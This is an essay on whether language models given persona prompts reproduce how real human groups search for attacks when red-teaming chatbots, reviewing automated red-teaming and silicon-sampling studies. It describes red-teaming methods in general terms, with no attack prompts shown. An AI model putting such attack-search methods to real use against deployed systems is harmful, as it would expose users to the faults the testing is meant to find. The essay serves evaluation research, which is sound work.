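# Do language models that simulate human groups reproduce how those groups search for attacks?

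## What is being simulated, and why it matters

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team them before release. Testers try to get the model to produce hateful, dangerous or private material, and they record what worked. Since 2022, researchers have also used one language model to attack another, and some now give the attacking model an identity, such as a nationality, a profession or a hacking crew.

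Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot to twenty communities, among them Hausa speakers in northern Nigeria, deaf teenagers in Ohio and retired dock workers in Rotterdam. It wants red-teamers from all twenty, since people who live differently may think of different attacks, but it manages to recruit from only three. For each of the other seventeen, someone gives a language model a paragraph describing a typical member and asks it to attack the chatbot as that person would. The developer ends up with several thousand attacks, and its safety documentation has a table with one row for each community. Three of the rows record what people did, but it is much harder to say what the seventeen simulated ones record.

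### How a model comes to play a person

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws one of the probable words, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers train the model on a vast number of documents, including books, code and web forums, until it predicts well how they continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn about people through this training. Predicting the next post in a forum thread requires some understanding of what the participants want and how each of them writes, so a model that predicts well has learned to simulate them. The paper calls these simulated characters personas.

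People hope a model could stand in for dock workers because dock workers wrote some of its training text. But Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that text seldom comes with a label saying who wrote it, and a passage that names a group may well be by an outsider. A model asked to answer as a dock worker may therefore produce what other people write about dock workers.

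A model with only this first training continues documents and does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version from OpenAI. About forty contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

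Developers have since changed the training procedure, but it still matters whose preferences they use. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A tuned model therefore already has a manner, learned from particular people, before anyone asks it to be a dock worker. Developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, which can get in the way when the task is to attack something.

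A persona prompt is text telling a model which person or kind of person to speak or act as. It makes some continuations more probable than others without changing the model itself. So it can draw only on what the model has already learned about a group and what the prompt's writer knows. If the training text held little about how Hausa speakers try to trick chatbots, and the writer doesn't know either, a longer biography won't help.

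### Attackers, targets and judges

The U.S. military coined the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in wargames. Red stood for the Soviet Union, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Cybersecurity borrowed the term, and AI companies took it from cybersecurity. The job has always involved pretending. A human red-teamer may have to play a harasser or a terrorist, invent that person's plan, and then judge whether the model's output would do harm. A salaried tester who plays an extremist is also an outsider imitating one, so the doubts about simulated attackers apply to some human red-teamers too.

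*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides one of the largest public collections of human attacks. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot behave badly and gathered 38,961 attacks, about 80 per cent of them from some fifty people. They collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether a worker's background was related to the kind of attack or its success. The collection is valuable, but it cannot be used to determine how any group attacks.

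In automated red-teaming, a program does the tester's work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the setup that most later work follows. An attacker model writes the attacks, a target model replies to them, and a judge decides which replies count as failures. The judge in that paper was a classifier trained to recognise offensive text. The simplest attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7 per cent) drew an offensive reply.

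That 3.7 per cent is an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a stated judge counted as successful. Success rates from different judges are hardly comparable, because judgements of the same attack can vary. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same attacks on a five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Automated judges can also be inconsistent. A researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that a model used as judge can score the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

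### More faults, different faults, the group's faults

Someone who recommends simulated attackers may be claiming any of the following:

- They find more faults than the testing they replace or supplement (the yield claim).
- They find different faults, which the other testing missed (the novelty claim).
- They find the faults that a given real group would find, by searching as that group would (the fidelity claim).

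The subject here is only the fidelity claim, that language models simulating human groups search for attacks the way those groups do. This claim needs to be kept separate from claims about yield and novelty because evidence for those can easily be mistaken for evidence of fidelity.

A high yield of attacks does not guarantee novelty. The most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies more than 40 per cent of the time, over ten times the rate of their simplest one, but it mostly repeated one trick, with 78 per cent of its questions containing the word "invisible". *Beyond Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people doing penetration testing (authorised hacking to find security holes). Participants helped by a language model found an average of 9.4 serious flaws each, against 4.1 for matched participants without one. As a group, they found 58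 flaws that the unaided group missed, but they missed 16 that the unaided group found, including a critical one.

A simulation can meet the yield and novelty claims without reproducing what the real group would find. Suppose a developer's chatbot has ten faults, and ordinary testing has found numbers 1 to 4. Simulated dock workers find 1 to 7, while real dock workers would find 1, 2, 8 and 9. The yield claim is true because the simulation found seven faults and ordinary testing found four, and the novelty claim is true because faults 5, 6 and 7 are new. But the simulation added nothing as a test of what dock workers would do, because it found only two of the four faults they would find, and the developer already knew about both.

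A simulation can also be an excellent copy of a group and nearly useless as an attacker. Retired dock workers, for example, might mostly try something obvious twice, get bored and leave. An accurate simulation would do the same, and a developer who chose persona prompts by their attack success rate would discard it. This is a real hazard because success rate is the standard measure in the field. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses it, together with variety of wording, to measure what personas add to automated attacks. Neither measure involves comparing the simulation with members of the group.

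The fidelity claim also assumes that groups differ in how they attack. This is plausible, but less well established than the enthusiasm for diverse red teams might suggest. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, had 225 people conduct 8,360 adversarial conversations with a chatbot. When the task was to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, half of the attackers were to be members of that group and half outsiders. Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded. However, raters from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for other raters.

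I would be a mistake to conclude that membership affects only judgment.

Two groups can succeed equally often using quite different methods, and their success rates would not show the difference. The study also gave every attacker generated instructions that specified which rule to break, which group to target and how hard to push. This left people less room to differ than an open task would have.

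### Why people want fidelity, and what its failure costs

The most obvious reason to use language models in place of people is to save money. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, note that organisations seldom stage simulated break-ins on their own networks because it is so expensive, and they ask whether language models could do it for small firms and charities that cannot afford human testers. Models also make it easier to work at scale, because one model can simulate twenty communities, or even two hundred, in an afternoon.

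Another reason to simulate red-teamers is to spare people distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own conscience) among red-teamers, even though they know they are talking to a machine. The crowdworkers Ganguli and colleagues recruited mostly enjoyed the task, though they could choose topics within their own tolerance. Marginalised groups face a further burden because the developer is asking them to rehearse the abuse aimed at them, often for little or no pay, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that such arrangements easily become exploitative.

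None of these motives requires fidelity by itself. If the aim is to save money or spare someone unpleasant work, the model only needs to attack well. Fidelity matters when the person being replaced was chosen because of who they are, as in the seventeen simulated rows of the developer's table. Forecasting also requires it. A defender who knew what a particular group would try first, and what it would do when that failed, could decide which weaknesses to fix soonest. A simulation that finds many weaknesses, but not in the order the group would, doesn't help with that decision.

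If the fidelity claim is false, the immediate harm is a false record, because the table shows deaf teenagers as consulted when nobody consulted them. Wang and colleagues connect this to a long history of outsiders speaking for others. They give an example from disability research, where researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones, although a blindfolded person does not deal with the world as a blind person does. They allow that simulation may be defensible as a supplement to human participants, for instance in a pilot study, or where taking part would expose people to distressing material.

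Filling the record's row for deaf teenagers with simulated results removes the reason to find out what real deaf teenagers would have tried. An empty row is at least embarrassing, and someone may eventually spend money on filling it. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies present red-teaming to the public and to governments as reassurance, so the error can mislead people well beyond the team that wrote the persona prompts.

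### How little direct evidence there is

A direct test of the fidelity claim would give simulated attackers and real members of the group the same target and compare how they searched. Few studies do anything like this. The closest one tests simulations of end users, the people security is meant to protect. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers were using persona-prompted models as "crash dummies" for security experiments with little check on whether the models behaved like people. It draws thirty tests from fifteen published studies of human subjects, on topics such as how much people disclose on a casual website compared with a formal one. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably do better.

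Even those middling scores need careful interpretation. For the eleven tests of behaviour, the researchers divide the rate of a behaviour in one condition by its rate in another. Their formula gives a score of 50 when the condition makes no difference (a ratio of 1), about 54 for a ratio of 1.4 in the right direction, and 95 for a ratio of about 63. The score rises with the size of the simulated effect, even past the size found in the original study, so a simulation that exaggerates the effect can outscore one that matches people exactly. Some configurations scored above 95 on behaviour tests, but those scores don't necessarily mean they simulated people accurately.

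Much of the evidence for or against fidelity therefore comes from other tasks, chiefly silicon sampling (using persona-prompted answers in place of answers from a sample of people) and economic games. This evidence can't be assumed to apply to attacks. A survey respondent picks one answer from a list, whereas an attacker has to think of something to try, read the response, and decide whether to continue, change course or give up. Attacking also depends on skill, tools and patience, and a model may have far more of all three than the people it is simulating.

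A model's failure to reproduce a group's survey answers probably tells us more about how well it simulates that group's attacks than success would. Pollsters have published a great deal of data on how groups answer multiple-choice questions, while hardly anyone has published anything on how they probe chatbots. If a model cannot reproduce the answers, there is reason to doubt that it reproduces the probing. But a model could get every survey percentage right and still fail to predict what a retired dock worker does after a chatbot's first refusal. Failure on surveys is weakest as evidence for attackers whose methods are on the public record, such as the hacking groups that security companies write reports about, because a model might reproduce their attacks better than their opinions.

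## Opinion surveys: four ways to match a group

The results of silicon sampling look contradictory, partly because researchers mean different things by "match". A simulation can match a group at four levels, and it can succeed at one while failing at another.

### The four levels

Suppose a pollster asks 50 dock workers and 50 teachers whether they trust chatbots. Forty dock workers and 20 teachers say yes, which makes 60 out of 100.

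An overall match means that the simulated population gives each answer as often as the real one. If 60 people in the real population say yes, a simulated population of the same size matches when 60 of its members say yes, no matter which 60 they are.

A subgroup match requires the same agreement within each group. If 30 simulated dock workers and 30 simulated teachers say yes, the total is still 60, but the simulation is 20 percentage points too low for dock workers and 20 too high for teachers.

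A correlation match means that answers go together in the simulation as they do in people. Say the pollster asks 100 dock workers whether they trust banks and whether they trust newspapers:

| | Trust both | Banks only | Newspapers only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dock workers | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Simulated dock workers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Half of the real dock workers trust banks and half trust newspapers, and the same is true of the simulated ones, so comparing one question at a time would show no difference. But the correlation between the two answers is 0.8 among the real workers, where 1 means the answers always match, and 0 among the simulated ones. Half of the simulated workers trust one institution and distrust the other, compared with only a tenth of the real ones.

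An individual match requires simulated people to resemble real people across all their answers. One test uses digital twins, each built from one real person's data and compared with that person. A simulation could contain the right 45, 5, 5 and 45 and still fail this test by giving those answers to the wrong people. Another test checks whether every real person has someone similar among the simulated ones. Suppose that real dock workers, asked three yes-or-no questions, always say yes to exactly two of them or to none, and that the four possible patterns are equally common. Each question then gets 50 per cent yes, and no two answers are correlated. A simulation that flips a coin for every answer reproduces both the percentages and the lack of correlation, but half of its respondents say yes to exactly one question or to all three, which no real dock worker does.

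A person attacking a chatbot makes a series of choices, and a simulation has to reproduce how those choices go together. For example, real dock workers who open with role-play might tend to give up after a refusal, while those who open with a blunt request might tend to rephrase it. A simulation could use each opening and each follow-up as often as the real group does and still pair them wrongly. So the fidelity claim requires at least a correlation match, and an overall match is weak evidence for it.

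### Two distances

Researchers need a number for how far apart two sets of answers are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a share p₁ of real people and a share q₁ of simulated people choose the first of k options, and so on, then

TV = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It doesn't account for how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

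The 1-Wasserstein distance does, for answers that have an order. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. For options one step apart, it is

W₁ = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₖ₋₁ − Gₖ₋₁|

where F₂ is the share of real people who chose either of the first two options, G₂ is the same share in the simulation, and so on. Two simulations of the same group show the difference:

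| | Disagree | Hard to say | Agree | TV | W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 50% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Simulation A | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Simulation B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both simulations misplace a fifth of the group. Simulation A moves those people one step and Simulation B moves them two, so B's Wasserstein distance is twice A's, but their total variation is the same. Attack strategies have no natural order (role-play isn't halfway between two other categories), so total variation suits them better.

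Researchers will miss a wrong correlation between answers if they apply either distance to one question at a time. For the dock workers' trust in banks and newspapers, total variation is 0 on each question but 0.40 over the four combinations of answers.

### How silicon sampling began

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had it predict how each person had voted. They proposed that a model's training text contains many patterns of association between ideas, attitudes and circumstances, and that a suitable persona prompt can draw out one group's pattern. They called this property algorithmic fidelity.

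Across three elections, their simulated votes had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real votes, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the field. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous scale underlies each two-way choice, and it tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. When a vote splits evenly, 0.90 means that about 86 per cent of the individual votes match. Associations between answers were also close to the human ones, with an average difference of 0.026 on Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. These results are evidence of an individual match and a correlation match, both of which have been harder to find since.

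The persona prompts made the task easier by including party and ideology. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, do the same in their personas for this survey, citing Argyle and colleagues as precedent. An American's party is usually enough to guess their vote, but nobody has found a fact about dock workers that predicts how they would attack a chatbot.

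In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers with people's on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, one of their findings was that simulation works much better for majority groups, especially white people. This is a problem for a developer who wants to simulate the communities it couldn't recruit.

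Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found two further problems. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on real respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked how warmly each felt towards social and political groups. The simulated answers varied far less than the real ones. They also changed with small changes in the prompt's wording, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months, so a developer who repeated a simulation a few months later might get different answers.

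### The overall answer

The favourable evidence is strongest for overall matches. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on research led from the London School of Economics and New York University that compared one synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the United Kingdom. The synthetic results closely matched those of the human panels. Using several human sources is good design because human panels also differ from one another, and it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match one panel more closely than another human panel does.

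Maier and colleagues (2025) tested models on purchase intent, which is how likely people say they are to buy a product. Their simulated consumers ranked products with about 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability, which is how closely people's answers agree when they are asked twice. For example, if two rounds of human answers correlated at 0.80, the model's ranking would correlate at about 0.72 with the human one. This could be useful to a company choosing which of ten shampoos to launch. It is a partial overall match, because a ranking can be right even if every simulated score is too high. It also does not show which customers want which shampoo.

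Elections are a stricter test, because a model can't have read the result of a vote that hasn't happened yet. Verasight, a polling firm, simulated 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026. It drew 1,000 personas for each state, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each persona would vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. Verasight reports that the forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight) and got 9 of the 14 winners right. Polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4 points and got 10 right.

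Verasight, which sells access to human panels, presents this as a defeat for synthetic polling, but the margin was only 1.9 points and one winner. However, the simulation depended on human data, because Verasight had adjusted the pool of personas to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's survey figures on party identification.

Simulations do worse on questions that pollsters seldom ask. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but its error reached 12.8 points on questions that were new or had drawn less attention. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If simulations are more accurate on familiar questions because of past polling, they will probably be less accurate for attackers, who have not been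 polled in this way.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates prediction from measurement. A forecaster can predict an election from economic growth and the president's approval rating without talking to any voters. Recht is sceptical of silicon sampling but calls language models excellent at prediction, and says the academic dispute is about measurement. The developer's table presents its seventeen simulated rows as if they were measurements. Predictions of what those communities would try could also be useful, but someone would need to check at least a few of them against real people.

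A simulation can also get the average about right when the distribution is badly wrong. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Singapore, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and personas with 14 demographic details. They simulated each respondent 30 times with a slow method, which asks the questions in small batches and resets the model each time, and 30 times with a fast method, which asks everything at once. The fast method was roughly as faithful as the slow one, or slightly more so, at half the cost.

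Over 27 questions on immigration and ethics, both methods produced averages moderately close to the real ones, typically about 0.4 standard deviations away (the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). But the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the spread of the real answers.

On seven of the ethical questions, the simulated answers did not vary. One question asked people to rate, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which one isn't entitled. Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20, while all 60,360 simulated answers from each method were 1. The same happened on the questions about theft and taking bribes.

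Those questions are the closest a values survey comes to asking who might abuse a system. Most people answer "never", so a simulation in which everyone says "never" gets most answers right. It leaves out the people who would allow some exceptions, and they may be the ones a red team most needs to hear from. Survey answers about fraud don't show who commits it, but a simulated population that doesn't disagree about cheating is unlikely to show the different ways people cheat.

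### Differences between groups

A simulation can be fairly accurate for a whole population but much less accurate for the groups within it. On average, THESEUS was 6.6 points off for the whole population, but 13.8 points off for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled every group towards an even split. If it understates Democrats' support for a policy and overstates Republicans' support, the two errors partly cancel in the total.

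In the Senate test, Verasight found that the simulation got the pattern of differences between groups mostly right (its correlation with a large voter poll was 0.79) but again made the differences too small. The worst errors were for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

Pew found the opposite when it tested digital twins against its high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins gave poor estimates of public opinion in general and were especially error-prone for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

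Both findings may be right. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models either shrank the differences between groups or exaggerated them. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Researchers therefore can't correct the simulations by stretching the differences between groups by a fixed amount, because the right correction depends on the topic and the model.

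Ratto also compared the models with a very crude method, giving every group the survey's average answer, and found the crude method more accurate. This can happen even when a simulation ranks the groups correctly. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of dock workers and 40 per cent of teachers trust chatbots. Assigning 60 per cent to both groups is wrong by 20 points each time. A simulation that puts dock workers at 95 per cent and teachers at 10 is wrong by 15 and 30 points, an average of 22.5.

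The models were least accurate for disadvantaged groups: people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they erased real differences in lived experience, such as access to services. Developers tend to want simulated red-teamers from groups they find hard to recruit, which include some of the groups for which Ratto found the models least accurate. Ratto's evidence concerns opinions, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding "retired dock worker" to a prompt makes the output more like what such a person would produce.

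### How answers go together

In the Singapore study, Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated among real people and among simulated ones, and checked whether the same pairs were strongly associated in both. A perfect copy would score 1, and a resample of the human data scored at least 0.998. On immigration, the slow method scored 0.28 and the fast method 0.42. On ethics, they scored 0.57 and 0.69. These scores overstate how well the simulation matches people, because the researchers had to leave out questions that every simulated person answered the same way. An answer that never varies can't be associated with any other.

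They also drew a map of each set of answers, placing two answers close together when the same respondents tended to choose both. They rotated and resized the simulated maps to fit the human ones as closely as possible, then scored the remaining mismatch from 0 to 1. The mismatch was between 0.47 and 0.76 for the simulations and at most 0.0004 for resampled human data. So GPT-5.4 came moderately close to Singaporeans' average opinions but combined those opinions in ways that Singaporeans don't.

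A researcher can also miss this kind of failure by measuring the wrong correlation. Suppose 80 per cent of dock workers and 20 per cent of teachers say yes to each of two questions. The answers are correlated across the two groups, but may be unrelated within each group. Kumagae and Kaneko show that one published correlation score detects only the pattern across groups. They built artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the human percentages for the respondent's demographic group, so the answers were uncorrelated within each group. On the World Values Survey, these respondents scored 0.994, while the highest score achievable with human data was 0.995.

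The same mistake would be easy to make with attackers. Even if a table correctly shows that one community uses role-play more and persists more than another, the people who use role-play may not be the ones who persist.

### Whole people

Kumagae and Kaneko's own measure compares complete respondents. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point, find the nearest simulated person, and record the distance. They do this for 100 real people at a time and take the 95th percentile, the distance that only the worst-served 5 per cent exceed. They then divide by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

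respondent coverage gap = (distance from people to the simulation) ÷ (distance from people to other people)

A value of 1 means the simulation covers the group as well as another human sample would, and higher values mean it leaves some people without a close counterpart. Separate human samples scored 1.00, as expected.

The researchers tested six models on two surveys of US residents. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. Artificial respondents, whose answers were drawn independently at random from the right percentages, scored 1.16 and 1.25. These lower scores mean they were closer to real people than any of the models' respondents were.

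That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the random method had access to the real percentages. When the researchers corrected the models' answers to fit those percentages, the models did better than the random method but still worse than a standard statistical method that also uses the correlations between pairs of questions. The six were mostly small or inexpensive models, and two stronger ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than the random method on the election survey. Simulating more people improved the results only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13.

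Three of the models produced respondents who clustered around typical people and failed to represent unusual ones. On the election survey, the other three produced respondents unusually far from any real one. In red-teaming, the clustering would lead a developer to miss attacks that unusual members of a group would try, while the unrealistic respondents would lead the developer to look for attacks that no member would think of.

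Digital twins face a harder test because each has to resemble one particular person. In Singapore, a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the real one about 40 per cent of the time. The immigration questions had three options, so random guessing would have matched a third of the time. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of about 0.20 between twins and their humans over 164 outcomes, which means a twin's answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

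The best evidence for individual matches comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Park and colleagues interviewed more than a thousand Americans at length and gave each transcript to a model, which answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these agents reached a relative accuracy of 85 per cent. Relative accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency when they retake the survey. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a relative accuracy of 85 per cent means the agent gets 68 per cent right. The division is fair because an agent shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers more consistently than that person does.

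The 85 per cent figure and the 0.20 correlation conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different data and questions, and because accuracy also rewards common answers. If nine in ten people say that theft is never justifiable, a twin that always gives that answer is 90 per cent accurate but doesn't identify who answers differently.

High individual accuracy doesn't ensure that correlations match either, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Ten of the 100 dock workers trusted either banks or newspapers but not both. If every worker's twin gives the same answer to both questions, the twins get 190 of the 200 answers right (95 per cent), but the correlation rises from 0.8 to 1 and the ten people with mixed views disappear.

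Park and colleagues' method also needs a long interview with every person it simulates. The developer in the earlier example turned to simulation because it couldn't recruit from seventeen communities. If it could recruit members for long interviews, it could ask them to attack the chatbot instead.

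## Caricature and flattening

Simulations tend to exaggerate the differences between groups, which is called caricature, or understate the differences among members of the same group, which is called flattening. One simulation can do both, although researchers sometimes present the two as competing diagnoses. Even with both faults, its overall answers can look right.

### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean answer. When a population consists of groups, its variance divides exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

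total variance = Σ wₖ(mₖ − m)² + Σ wₖvₖ

Group k makes up a share wₖ of the population, with mean mₖ and variance vₖ, and the population mean is m. Caricature makes the variance between groups, Σwₖ(mₖ − m)², larger than it is among real people, while flattening makes the average variance within groups, Σwₖvₖ, smaller.

Suppose 100 dock workers and 100 teachers attack a chatbot, and someone records whether each of them opens with role-play (1) or with something else (0):

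| | Dock workers | Teachers | Everyone | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simulated | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The simulation matches the real overall percentage and total variance, but group membership explains 64 per cent of the variance among simulated people, compared with 4 per cent among real people. A developer who trusted the simulation would treat role-play as a dock workers' tactic, even though four in ten teachers use it too.

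Either error can occur without the other. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4 gave every simulated respondent the same answer to some ethical questions, which is flattening without caricature. A simulation could also exaggerate the differences between group means while preserving all the variation within each group, which would make its total variance too large.

Many studies report only the share of variance that group membership explains, and that share does not separate caricature from flattening. For example, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

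Flattening alone would produce some of the rise in the between-group share of variance from 10 to 60 per cent, which the paper calls a caricature. If the simulation had the group means exactly right but only a quarter of the variance within groups, the between-group part would stay at 10, the within-group part would fall from 90 to 22.5, and the share would rise to 31 per cent. For flattening alone to raise the share to 60 per cent, the within-group part would have to fall below 7. So caricature probably contributed, though the share doesn't show how much.

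The same caution applies to a result from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. They divided 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey into three socioeconomic groups and had a small Llama model simulate each person. They computed a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and approaches 1 when they form tight, separate clusters. The real people scored −0.02 and the simulated people scored 0.19. Exaggerating the differences between groups would raise the score, and so would understating the variation within them.

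A simulation with both errors can still get the direction of a difference right, as the one in the table does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do, but their answers correctly predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, on three of the four group comparisons tested. Knowing the direction may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two communities is more likely to try role-play, but it isn't enough for one who wants to know what else each community will try.

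### Measuring caricature without a human sample

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents an early method for detecting caricature in open-ended text. It defines a caricature as text that makes its subject identifiable (individuation) by overstating the subject's distinctive features (exaggeration), and tests for each property.

To measure individuation, they had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a particular persona and 100 on the same topic as an unspecified "person". They trained a classifier on four fifths of the comments to tell the two sets apart and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a persona that the classifier can't distinguish from the default can't be a caricature.

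For exaggeration, they also had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic given. The comments by the unspecified "person" served as the text on the topic alone. They used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, to draw an axis from the topic to the persona. If s is a set's average similarity to the persona end of that axis, then

exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s(topic alone)) ÷ (s(persona alone) − s(topic alone))

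Scores range from 0, where the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, to 1, where it writes as if it had been given no topic.

The researchers tried 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. In the interviews, the classifier identified every persona with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In the forum, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The simulated non-binary person, for example, wrote about identity when the topic was computers and electronics. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. This suggests that a narrow assignment might produce attackers who are less caricatured than those produced by a general instruction to attack a chatbot.

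The method needs no human data, so researchers can use it on groups that nobody has surveyed. But it therefore compares a simulated persona only with the model's own portrayal of that persona. It could flag a simulated deaf teenager whose every attack is about deafness, but it couldn't show whether real deaf teenagers attack that way. It can also miss stereotypes that stay on topic. For example, one simulated woman wrote happily about her new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona had a low exaggeration score.

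### Members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues supplied the missing human comparison. They recruited 3,200 people for a study of 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions in the persona of a member. The researchers collected 100 answers from each source for each identity and question.

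They used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders. The question of what it is like to have a given identity in America gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

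Models sound like outsiders for only some groups and some questions. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively, because neither identities nor personas changed the answers much. Inventing an attack is more like answering the open questions, where the effect did appear.

Flattening was much more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while a real participant described using two sets of pronouns and found the matter "a bit complicated".

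Those models date from 2023, but newer studies still find flattening. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, lists six studies that found too little variance in models' answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested a model trained to predict people's answers in social-science experiments. On the median question, its answers had 0.49 times the standard deviation of people's answers, and on 28 questions it predicted the same answer for everyone.

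### Text about a group

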